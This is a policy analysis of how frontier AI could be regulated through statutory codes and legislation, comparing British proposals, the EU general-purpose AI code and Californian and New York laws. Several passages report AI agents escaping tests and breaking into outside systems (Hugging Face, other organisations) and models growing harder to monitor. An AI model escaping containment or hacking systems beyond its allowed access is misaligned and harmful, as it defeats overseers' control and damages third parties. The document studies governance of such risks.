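The frameworks that companies published in 2025 show how much room they have to set their own thresholds. The same model could cross one company's threshold and stay below another's. On biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's "high" threshold was whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Meta looked at whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model might stay below the threshold if other tools already offered the same help. xAI's main measure was whether its model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on the subject, which measures how often the model refuses,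 while OpenAI's threshold concerns what the model can do.

A code could make these tests comparable. It might describe a trial in which people with ordinary scientific training attempt a set of harmless laboratory tasks, with half the people using the model and half using only a search engine. Developers would then all report the same measure. But the trial would not show how large a difference is too large. If people using the model completed 10% more of the steps, somebody would still have to decide whether the benefits of releasing the model justified the extra danger.

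Britain has made this kind of decision for other technologies. For nuclear power stations and other industrial hazards, HSE's guidance treats a one in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the most a member of the public should have to tolerate, and one in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers can work with those figures because they have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and operators fail. Nobody has comparable records for frontier AI. In *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament, Rough (2026) notes that experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

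A regulator could start with cruder limits, such as barring from general sale any model that gives novices substantial help with a weapon capable of killing thousands of people. There would still be plenty of room for dispute, but a company could no longer choose a threshold far above everyone else's. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks the government should decide what risk is acceptable because it answers to Parliament. If that is right, the limits belong in regulations that both Houses have to approve. The code could then explain how to measure a model against them.

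### A duty for the code to explain

The other difficulty is that British law places no general duty on frontier developers to control severe risks, so ministers could not issue such a code today even if they had a good draft. The closest existing duty is probably section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, which requires employers to protect people other than their staff from risks created by the business, "so far as is reasonably practicable".

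Courts interpret section 3 broadly. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), prosecutors charged the museum over poorly maintained cooling towers that contained legionella. The museum argued that nobody had shown that the bacteria had escaped to where passers-by could breathe them in. The Court of Appeal held that the possibility of danger was enough. On that reasoning, an AI lab in London that lost control of an AI agent able to disable hospital equipment might be in breach before anyone was hurt.

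HSE can issue approved codes on section 3 with a minister's consent, and they would carry the reversed burden of proof. But this power is poorly suited to a frontier AI code. The code could cover only health and safety, not fraud or the theft of state secrets. It would reach Google DeepMind's work in London but probably not a model that a company built in California and sold online in the UK. HSE's inspectors also have no experience of testing AI models. A new Act would take longer, but Parliament could write its duties for the companies that matter most.

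### The cyber bill's clause on AI agents

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is not yet law, already includes a power to issue a code. Since the Lords' report stage on 26 October 2026, it has also included a clause on loss of control of AI agents.

The government's stated aims for the clause are fairly narrow. The Cabinet Office said ministers wanted to protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the amendment, tabled on 19 October, would help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Regulations and a consultation with industry are to follow. Smith reads the clause as giving the government very broad discretion over AI companies anywhere in the world.

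These accounts are compatible. A minister may want a power to investigate failures at power stations and still draft it widely enough for other uses. Its reach in practice will depend on regulations the government has not yet written.

Parliament had little time to examine the clause. UK Parliament's list of the bill's stages shows that the Lords committee stage ended on 3 September. Ministers tabled the AI amendment more than six weeks later, one week before the report stage. Members therefore never went through it line by line in committee, although they had done so with the clauses on the code.

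The bill could eventually provide everything a statutory code needs, at least for some developers. If an electricity company relied on a developer's model, regulations could treat the developer as a critical supplier and give it duties. The minister could then explain those duties in a code, and clause 38 would set the code's legal effect. This would be much quicker than passing a separate frontier AI bill.

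But the bill exists to protect the networks and computer systems behind essential services. If an AI agent that a hospital uses to schedule operations exceeded its instructions and locked staff out of the records, the incident would clearly fall within the bill's purpose. If the same developer's chatbot helped someone make a nerve agent at home, no essential service would have failed, and a code under the bill would probably not cover it. The code might also not cover a model that only its developer's staff can use, because no hospital or power station depends on it yet. Such a code could therefore cover one important part of the Seoul commitments and leave out the risks for which companies wrote most of their thresholds.

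Martin reports that the Lords' National Resilience Committee also thought the bill's scope was too narrow and urged ministers to widen it, though the committee was concerned with cyber security in general.

### The ICO's code on AI and automated decisions

The ICO is due to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Unlike a frontier AI code, it can explain duties that already exist in statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations have more freedom to let software make important decisions about people without human involvement. In return, they have to tell the person about the decision and let them respond to it, challenge it and have a human reconsider it.

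In a typical case, a bank uses a model to refuse loans. The customer has a right to human intervention, but a clerk who approves every refusal in two seconds has not really intervened. The code could set out what the clerk should see, how long a review should take and when the clerk should be able to overrule the model. A court would then have to take that advice into account, as it does with the Children's code.

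The bank would have these duties whether it used the newest model from OpenAI or a scoring system from the 1990s. The duties depend on how personal data is handled, so most of them fall on the organisation making the decision. A frontier developer would have to consider the code mainly when it trained models on personal data or made decisions about its own users.

The legal duty to keep personal data secure may be more closely linked to the Seoul commitments. Researchers have shown that models can memorise parts of their training data, including names and contact details. If the weights contain personal data, the duty could apply to the weights themselves. The ICO might then be able to ask a developer how it protects them, a subject on which Wang and colleagues found very little public evidence. But the ICO's concern would be the people in the data, and a model trained to design proteins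 could be far more dangerous to lose while containing no personal data.

This code will still be a useful trial of the longer procedure in the 2025 Act. Ministers will be able to see how long the procedure takes for AI and whether the text is out of date by the end.

### What Parliament's committees recommended

Two parliamentary committees asked for stronger AI law in the autumn of 2026, for different reasons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, reported first. It had begun its inquiry in July 2025, held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions.

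The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee wanted Parliament to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to risk, with strong penalties. The report also has sections on prior approval for high-risk activities and on due diligence and transparency duties. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) described the proposed regulator as an oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the whole AI supply chain.

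The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting a remedy. Its examples, which include sexualised deepfakes and software that profiles prisoners, differ from the catastrophic risks in the Seoul text, but its argument about responsibility applies to both. It found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their models, although those businesses are often less able to spot or fix a fault. If a frontier AI Act put its duties on developers, it would also need to stop them from transferring those duties by contract. Otherwise a small company could be held responsible for a model it had no means of testing.

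The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how the second committee began its work on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and later questioned the AI Security Institute and senior officials.

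Its report, *Guardrails for growth*, followed on 18 November. It identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, all relevant to a code. The second and third columns below show one way to divide the work between an Act and a code.

| Gap the committee found | What an Act would need to provide | What a code could explain |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Who sets the limits, and how Parliament approves them | How to measure a model against them |
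| No statutory power to get access to models | A power to demand access, with penalties for refusal | How long before release, and in what form |
| No independent verification of safety claims | A duty to let approved testers check them | What makes a tester competent and independent |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | A duty that applies before release | Which tests to run before staff use a model, and how to isolate it |
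| No safety evidence required before release | A duty to produce the evidence | What it should contain |
| No compulsory incident reporting | A duty to report, with a deadline | Which near misses count |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Stop notices and a right of appeal | Very little |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | A stricter duty for anyone who publishes a model's weights | How to test whether users can remove the safeguards |
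| Inadequate liability and redress | Who can claim, and from whom | What a careful developer would have done |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protection from dismissal and other retaliation | How to run a confidential reporting channel |

Every item in the table needs an Act first, and some hardly need a code. The power to stop a release, for example, is something a regulator either has or doesn't have. Codes are more useful where the Act can state a duty in one sentence but the method of meeting it will change, as with safety evidence, containment and near misses.

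The committee lists five approaches that may all be necessary: a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, targeted rules for known risks, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm could serve as the missing parent duty. But people use general-purpose models for nearly everything, including writing fraudulent emails, and no developer can prevent every harmful use. Parliament would probably have to limit the duty to severe harms, or to the steps a reasonable developer would take. Developers would want to know what either limit meant, and a code could explain it.

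The committee also points out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or learn about an incident. Nor does it guarantee that anything will happen if the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee adds that most leading developers are American or Chinese, and that Chinese companies increasingly publish their models' weights. A British duty would do little about a model that anyone can download from abroad, which is one reason the committee argues for an international convention.

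### The government's position

Ministers avoided committing to a frontier AI law but kept the option open in principle. Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later, Narayan said it would "legislate wherever necessary". Breese described the government as wanting to lead the world on AI regulation but struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has since rejected a frontier AI law.

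The government's alternative relies heavily on the AI Security Institute. Narayan told the human rights committee that the institute "complements" existing regulators by adding a deeper understanding of models before deployment, according to UK Parliament's record of his evidence. He gave its contacts with Ofcom as an example. In his October statement to Parliament, he said the institute has more than 100 technical staff and promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. The government also plans to support AI verification, which means checking whether companies' claims about how they built and tested a model are true.

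This division of labour is reasonable for risks that a regulator already covers. If the institute finds that a chatbot gives children instructions for self-harm, for example, it can tell Ofcom, which may have a duty to enforce. But no British regulator has a clear duty to enforce against the developer of a model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon. The institute can warn the developer and ministers can ask it not to release the model, but the developer decides whether to release it.

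Better verification would have the same problem. It could show that a company had released a model despite crossing its own threshold, which outsiders could not establish about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ministers could publish the finding, and the embarrassment might change the company's mind. If it didn't, ministers could not force the company to keep its promise, because the promise would not be legally binding.

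## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Unlike Britain, the European Union already has a statute that puts safety duties on frontier AI developers and a code that explains how to meet them. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. This short record is the only direct evidence of how these companies respond to a code backed by law.

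### Binding duties and an optional code

Article 53 of the Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to document the model, inform the businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act defines mainly by the computing power used in training. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Act states each of these parent duties in a few lines.

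*Article 56* requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to encourage codes that cover both sets of duties. The Commission then assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. It approved the current code on 1 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Parliament has no vote on a code, so it has even less control than the British Parliament under the negative procedure. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission can impose common rules instead, much as Australia's eSafety Commissioner can replace a weak industry code with a standard.

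Adherence to the code is optional. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 are not.

### What a signature is worth

A company that signs and follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises to focus enforcement against signatories on whether they follow the code, which should make supervision more predictable. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must also take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine.

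Adherence to the code is not a safe harbour. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity with the Act. Under *Article 55*, only a European harmonised standard (a technical standard written at the Commission's request) gives that presumption. The code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, also state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Two academic papers, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), incorrectly describe adherence as giving a "presumption of conformity".

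The Commission could find that an AI developer had breached Article 55 even if the developer had followed every measure in the EU code. Following the code gives the developer a good argument that it complied, and probably a sympathetic regulator, but not the legal protection that a British forum gets from following Ofcom's code.

A company that doesn't sign the code has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that the company compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps, and warn that it may receive more requests for information. This is stricter than the comply-or-explain rule in British telecoms law, because the company also has to show that its alternative is good enough. As written, the requirement comes close to reversing the burden of proof. The Commission would probably still have to prove an infringement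 before it could impose a fine, and no court has yet considered how that burden fits with the company's duty to show compliance.

### How the code was written

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on companies' internal governance. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a Commission announcement, the process had more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, rightsholders and campaign groups. Work began at the end of September 2024. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took written comments on each.

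Much of the argument was about which risks every company would have to assess. The first draft's list included large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The third draft had only four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies needed only to consider the others. Campaign groups and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected, because the Act expressly protects fundamental rights. The final text is a compromise in which the same four risks always count as systemic, but a company must also follow a structured process to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

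Google and Meta both publicly criticised the drafts in early 2025, and Google's complaints included the requirement to let outsiders test models. The code kept that requirement, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need external evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. The second exception could apply often, because few organisations have the skills and security to test a frontier model.

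The Act required a code by 2 May 2025. It appeared on 10 July, ten weeks late, after what Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* describes as substantive disagreements between stakeholders. The experts still finished it a little over nine months after they started and 11 months after the Act came into force. That is about as fast as the quickest of the British codes, and the deadline probably helped.

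### The safety and security chapter

The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. Its ten commitments follow a model roughly from planning to use.

| Stage | What the developer commits to do |
|---|---|
| Framework (Commitment 1) | Write a safety and security framework, put it into practice, keep it up to date and notify the AI Office |
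| Risk identification (2) | List the systemic risks and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm |
| Risk analysis (3) | Gather outside information, test the model, estimate each risk and keep monitoring after release |
| Decision (4) | Set criteria for an acceptable risk, then decide whether to go on developing, selling or using the model |
| Mitigation (5 and 6) | Make the model safer, and protect it from theft and unauthorised access |
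| Model report (7) | Send the AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market |
| Responsibility (8) | Decide who in the company manages the risks, and give them enough resources |
| Incidents (9) | Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay |
| Records (10) | Document all of this and publish summaries where necessary |

Most of these have a counterpart in the Seoul commitments. The fourth has the same weakness as its Seoul counterpart, because the developer writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk. The code improves on Seoul by allowing a regulator to see and challenge those criteria.

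The code is more exact about timing than the Seoul text, which set no deadline for Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the code, a developer must send its report to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report first. But the public may get only a summary, so the British parliamentarians who complained about Google would still have had to rely on the company's account or the Commission's.

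A code can add detail to a short legal duty. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code's commitment on incidents gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the code's examples of safety mitigations in Measure 5.1, including filtering training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted users first. A developer can choose among them or use a newer method, provided the remaining risk is acceptable. The security commitment sensibly exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

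### Measure 8.1 in detail

Under Measure 8.1 of the code, a company has to define and assign four responsibilities for managing risk. The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) lists them as risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance.

In a typical AI company, a board committee might oversee the risks. The head of research would own the risks, because the research teams create them. A chief risk officer would support and monitor those teams, and an internal auditor would tell the board whether the arrangement worked. The code treats the measure as fulfilled if a company divides the work in roughly this way. One condition is that the executive who monitors the risks does not also run research or product development. A company whose chief scientist both built the models and approved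 their safety would therefore have to justify its arrangement or change it.

This amounts to a small safe harbour for the measure, but not for Article 55 itself. It is also easy to check, because the AI Office can ask for an organisation chart, the committee's minutes and the risk officer's job description. Those documents would not show whether the risk officer could actually stop a profitable release. Measure 8.2 partly addresses this by requiring enough staff, money, information and computing power for the people responsible. Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture", which is much harder to check.

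The October report concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needed clarification. It interprets the measure by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist. Companies had already been working from the text for 15 months, so the help came late. But the report suggests a way to refine a code without formally revising it, which may suit a subject where a revision would restart old arguments.

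### Who signed and who refused

The first list had 26 signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, because more firms had left than joined. Those that left were small firms, not large developers. The 16 companies that first made the Seoul commitments divide as follows.

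| Position on the EU code | Original Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| Signed all of it | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI |
| Not on the list | G42, Inflection AI, Meta, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

Some of the companies in the last row may not need to sign, because they don't sell a model in Europe that the safety chapter would cover. But Meta chose not to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act.

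xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation. By opting out of two chapters it lost the benefits of signing them, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Google signed everything but warned that the rules might slow the development of AI in Europe, particularly if they departed from existing copyright law or exposed trade secrets. Anthropic was more enthusiastic and said the code matched its own views on transparency and safety.

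More than half of the Seoul companies, including most of the leading American developers, therefore accepted the safety chapter without being promised a safe harbour. A simpler relationship with the regulator seems to have been enough, probably because they would otherwise have had to build a separate case for compliance and defend it alone. The signatures are limited evidence of what the companies will do, however, because nearly all the leading developers also signed at Seoul and then followed through unevenly.

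### Enforcement since August 2026

According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

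The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. According to him, the AI Office assumed that companies had used that period to prepare their documents, and had either signed the code or complied with "its three chapters another way". If he is right, the code has become the benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

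A harder test came from the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission some documents. The AI Office found them insufficient and asked for more in October, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Office asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. The Office also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

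No formal proceedings had begun by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing investigations of both companies that would open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies.

The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, and both attacks happened during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had doubted in October that the Act extended to this. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported similar doubts in September, just after Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a test.

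The code's wording is broad enough to cover internal testing, since it commits its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the AI Act, so this commitment adds little if the Act's own reporting duty excludes such testing. A British Act that left out internal testing would have the same gap.

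The AI Office has at least been quicker than the ICO was with Imgur. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is a small team to examine the world's most advanced models, but it has far fewer companies to watch than the ICO does.

Any fine is likely to take much longer. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which the five-year limit on fining a company would restart after any of six investigative steps, up to a maximum of ten years. Companies under investigation would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. These rules suggest that the Commission expects long, hard-fought cases.

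### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed many of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. It did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. It did remove the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, on the ground that a code with such limited legal effect didn't need formal approval.

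It was never clear what general validity would have meant for a company that hadn't signed. The change makes this code less likely to bind Meta directly, although the Commission can still impose common rules if the AI Office decides that the code is inadequate. The Omnibus also put the AI Office in sole charge of many AI systems whose maker built the underlying model, and gave it the power to inspect premises within the EU. These powers help more with finished products such as chatbots than with an unreleased model on a server in California.

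In September 2026 the Commission still offered the July 2025 version of the code. Under Article 56, the AI Office is to encourage reviews "as appropriate", but the article sets no date for one. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, discusses how to apply the text consistently. These discussions may be enough for small questions, but the code was written before the escapes of 2026, when its drafters had less reason to concentrate on what agents might do during a test.

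### Measuring practice against the code

In April 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues compared the third draft of the code with documents that developers had already published. For most of the safety measures, they found at least five companies describing something similar. This weakens the complaint that the code's requirements are impossible to meet, though the documents don't prove that companies do what they describe.

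In July 2026, just before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code, as Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. This comparison gives outsiders something to check, but the company chose what to include.

The tests themselves may be inadequate. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) analysed 194,955 questions from public benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The questions focused heavily on bias and false statements and neglected the abilities that most worry safety researchers. The paper concludes that public benchmarks alone cannot supply the evidence the code requires. A company that relied only on them would therefore fall short of the code's requirements, but this doesn't show that leading developers do, because they also run private tests.

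*Regulating AI Agents* examines the code's text rather than the companies, and finds that the safety chapter expressly covers some dangers of agents, such as collusion with other AI systems. It is harder to find out whether developers test for collusion, because only they and the AI Office can read the reports containing the detailed evidence. By contrast, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Californian law requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from internal use. Independent researchers will find it easier to grade companies under that rule than under the EU's.

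### Objections to the code

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in April 2025 that the drafting favoured large technology companies, which had their own workshops with the experts while most other participants had to rely on written comments and crowded online meetings. Separate meetings were defensible because the companies know their systems best and would have to apply the rules, but the meetings did give them an advantage. The code's narrower list of compulsory risks and its exceptions to outside testing suited the developers, but the duty to send a regulator a full report on each model did not.

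Companies complained more about the burden. The drafters answered in the code itself that it helps developers meet their obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens", as quoted in Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. This is legally correct, because a company can ignore the code and still comply with the Act. It is less convincing in practice, because if the AI Office judges everyone by the three chapters, a developer that prefers another method has to do extra work to defend it. The drafters did reduce the burden on smaller companies by letting them put less detail in their model reports.

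The text is also vague in places, relying on words such as "appropriate", "acceptable" and "state-of-the-art" that two careful companies could read differently. The drafters chose this flexibility partly to avoid tying developers to the methods of 2025, and the safety chapter says that developers who find a more efficient way to get equal or better results should receive credit for it. That is a good reason to leave the choice of test open, but a weaker one for letting each company decide what level of risk is acceptable, because better technology will not settle that question.

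Others think the code requires too little of the regulator. In an open letter described by Uuk, three European policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to enforce the Act and the code in full, with measures ranging from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office can already demand access to a model, but they were concerned that it may lack the people and equipment to use that access.

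## Codes or detailed legislation for frontier AI

The case for putting the detail of frontier AI law in a code instead of an Act rests on four claims:

1. Frontier AI changes faster than legislators can amend an Act.
2. In practice, regulators revise codes faster than legislators amend Acts.
3. Regulators and outside experts write better technical detail than legislators.
4. Companies will follow a code even where no binding rule stands behind a particular line.

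If the first claim is false, legislators can correct an Act in time, so the Act can contain the detail. If any of the other three claims is false, a code may be no better than an outdated Act.

Jonas Schuett and colleagues set out an early version of the case in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). A principle might require AI systems to be safe, while a rule might require a company to test each model under a named protocol. Rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but they go out of date and can turn into box-ticking. Principles last longer but cost more to enforce. Schuett and colleagues ask how specific each requirement should be and who should specify it, and apply these questions to nine safety practices, including testing, information-sharing and the protection of model weights.

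It advised starting with principles, closely supervising how companies applied them, urgently building regulators' expertise, and moving towards rules as the field matured. A code issued under a short statutory duty suits this sequence because the regulator can make the code more specific without any change to the Act. But the advice assumed that companies were best placed to improve safety practices, and following it would leave the public badly exposed if regulators never supervised those companies closely.

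### Whether AI changes faster than Acts

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Britain took more than four years to turn its first full proposals on online safety into an Act.

However, legislators can move quickly when they want to. Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 in a single Saturday to stop the owners of the Scunthorpe steelworks from closing its blast furnaces. In California, SB 53, the state's main frontier AI law, was introduced in January 2025 and signed that September. By November 2026 the governor had signed two more laws on independent checks of AI systems (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).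 Emergency Acts are a poor model for AI, because members have only hours to read them and Parliament seldom passes one before the emergency. But a legislature that revisits its AI laws every year could keep up with the technology reasonably well.

The basic duties also go out of date more slowly than the technology. A duty to report serious incidents would have made as much sense in 2023 as it does now. The definition of a serious incident is more likely to become outdated. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

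In July 2026, during the first year of California's AI safety law, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the incident serious enough to meet the reporting threshold. Nobody had been hurt, but a regulator would plainly want to hear about such an escape. The claim about speed therefore holds for definitions, thresholds and test methods, but is a much weaker argument against putting duties in an Act.

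### What California and New York fixed in law

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the obvious statutes to compare with a code. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds Illinois to the states with frontier AI laws. The federal government has no equivalent law and, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, has opposed the states' attempts.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

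| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million | Much the same |
| Fixed in law | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; answer to a new office in the state's financial regulator |
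| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Left to the company's framework | Risk thresholds, choice of tests, safeguards, use of outside evaluators | The same |

Large developers in California must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

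Both laws set exact requirements for paperwork and dates but let the company decide what is safe enough, so neither is fully prescriptive legislation. In that respect, they resemble a law that simply made the Seoul commitments binding.

Supporters see this restraint as a strength. AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right first step for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a similar case, provided the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), SB 53 tries to solve a timing problem, since acting too early may entrench bad policy and waiting may leave serious risks unaddressed. The law therefore makes companies produce evidence that can inform later rules.

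In November 2026 California's government published recommendations that go further, though they are not yet law. They say that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline safety standards, and that independent testing should be compulsory during training, development and deployment. This is roughly the move towards rules that Schuett and colleagues predicted, but it came within a year of SB 53 taking effect. Escapes by AI models prompted it at least as much as any maturing of safety practice did.

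### A compute threshold in numbers

Both states decide which models to cover by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train them. Their legislators copied the threshold of 10^26 operations from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023.

California's threshold counts the computing power used in a model's original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which the developer rewards the model for good answers) or other material changes. In 2025 the main worry was that the threshold would cover too many companies. In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Orrick expected more models to cross it as computing power grew.

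The opposite problem appeared on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on Twitter that this figure already includes the later stages of training, so counting them would not bring the models over the threshold. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, could still have used more. If they did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California law, but many of its models do not legally count as frontier models.

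A hypothetical model shows how much depends on the count. It has 200 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers that it uses to process each word, and the developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the original run uses

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations.

Reinforcement learning adds 3 × 10^25, for a total of 7.8 × 10^25, which is 22% below California's threshold. If the developer doubled the reinforcement learning compute, the total would be 1.08 × 10^26 and California's law would cover the model.

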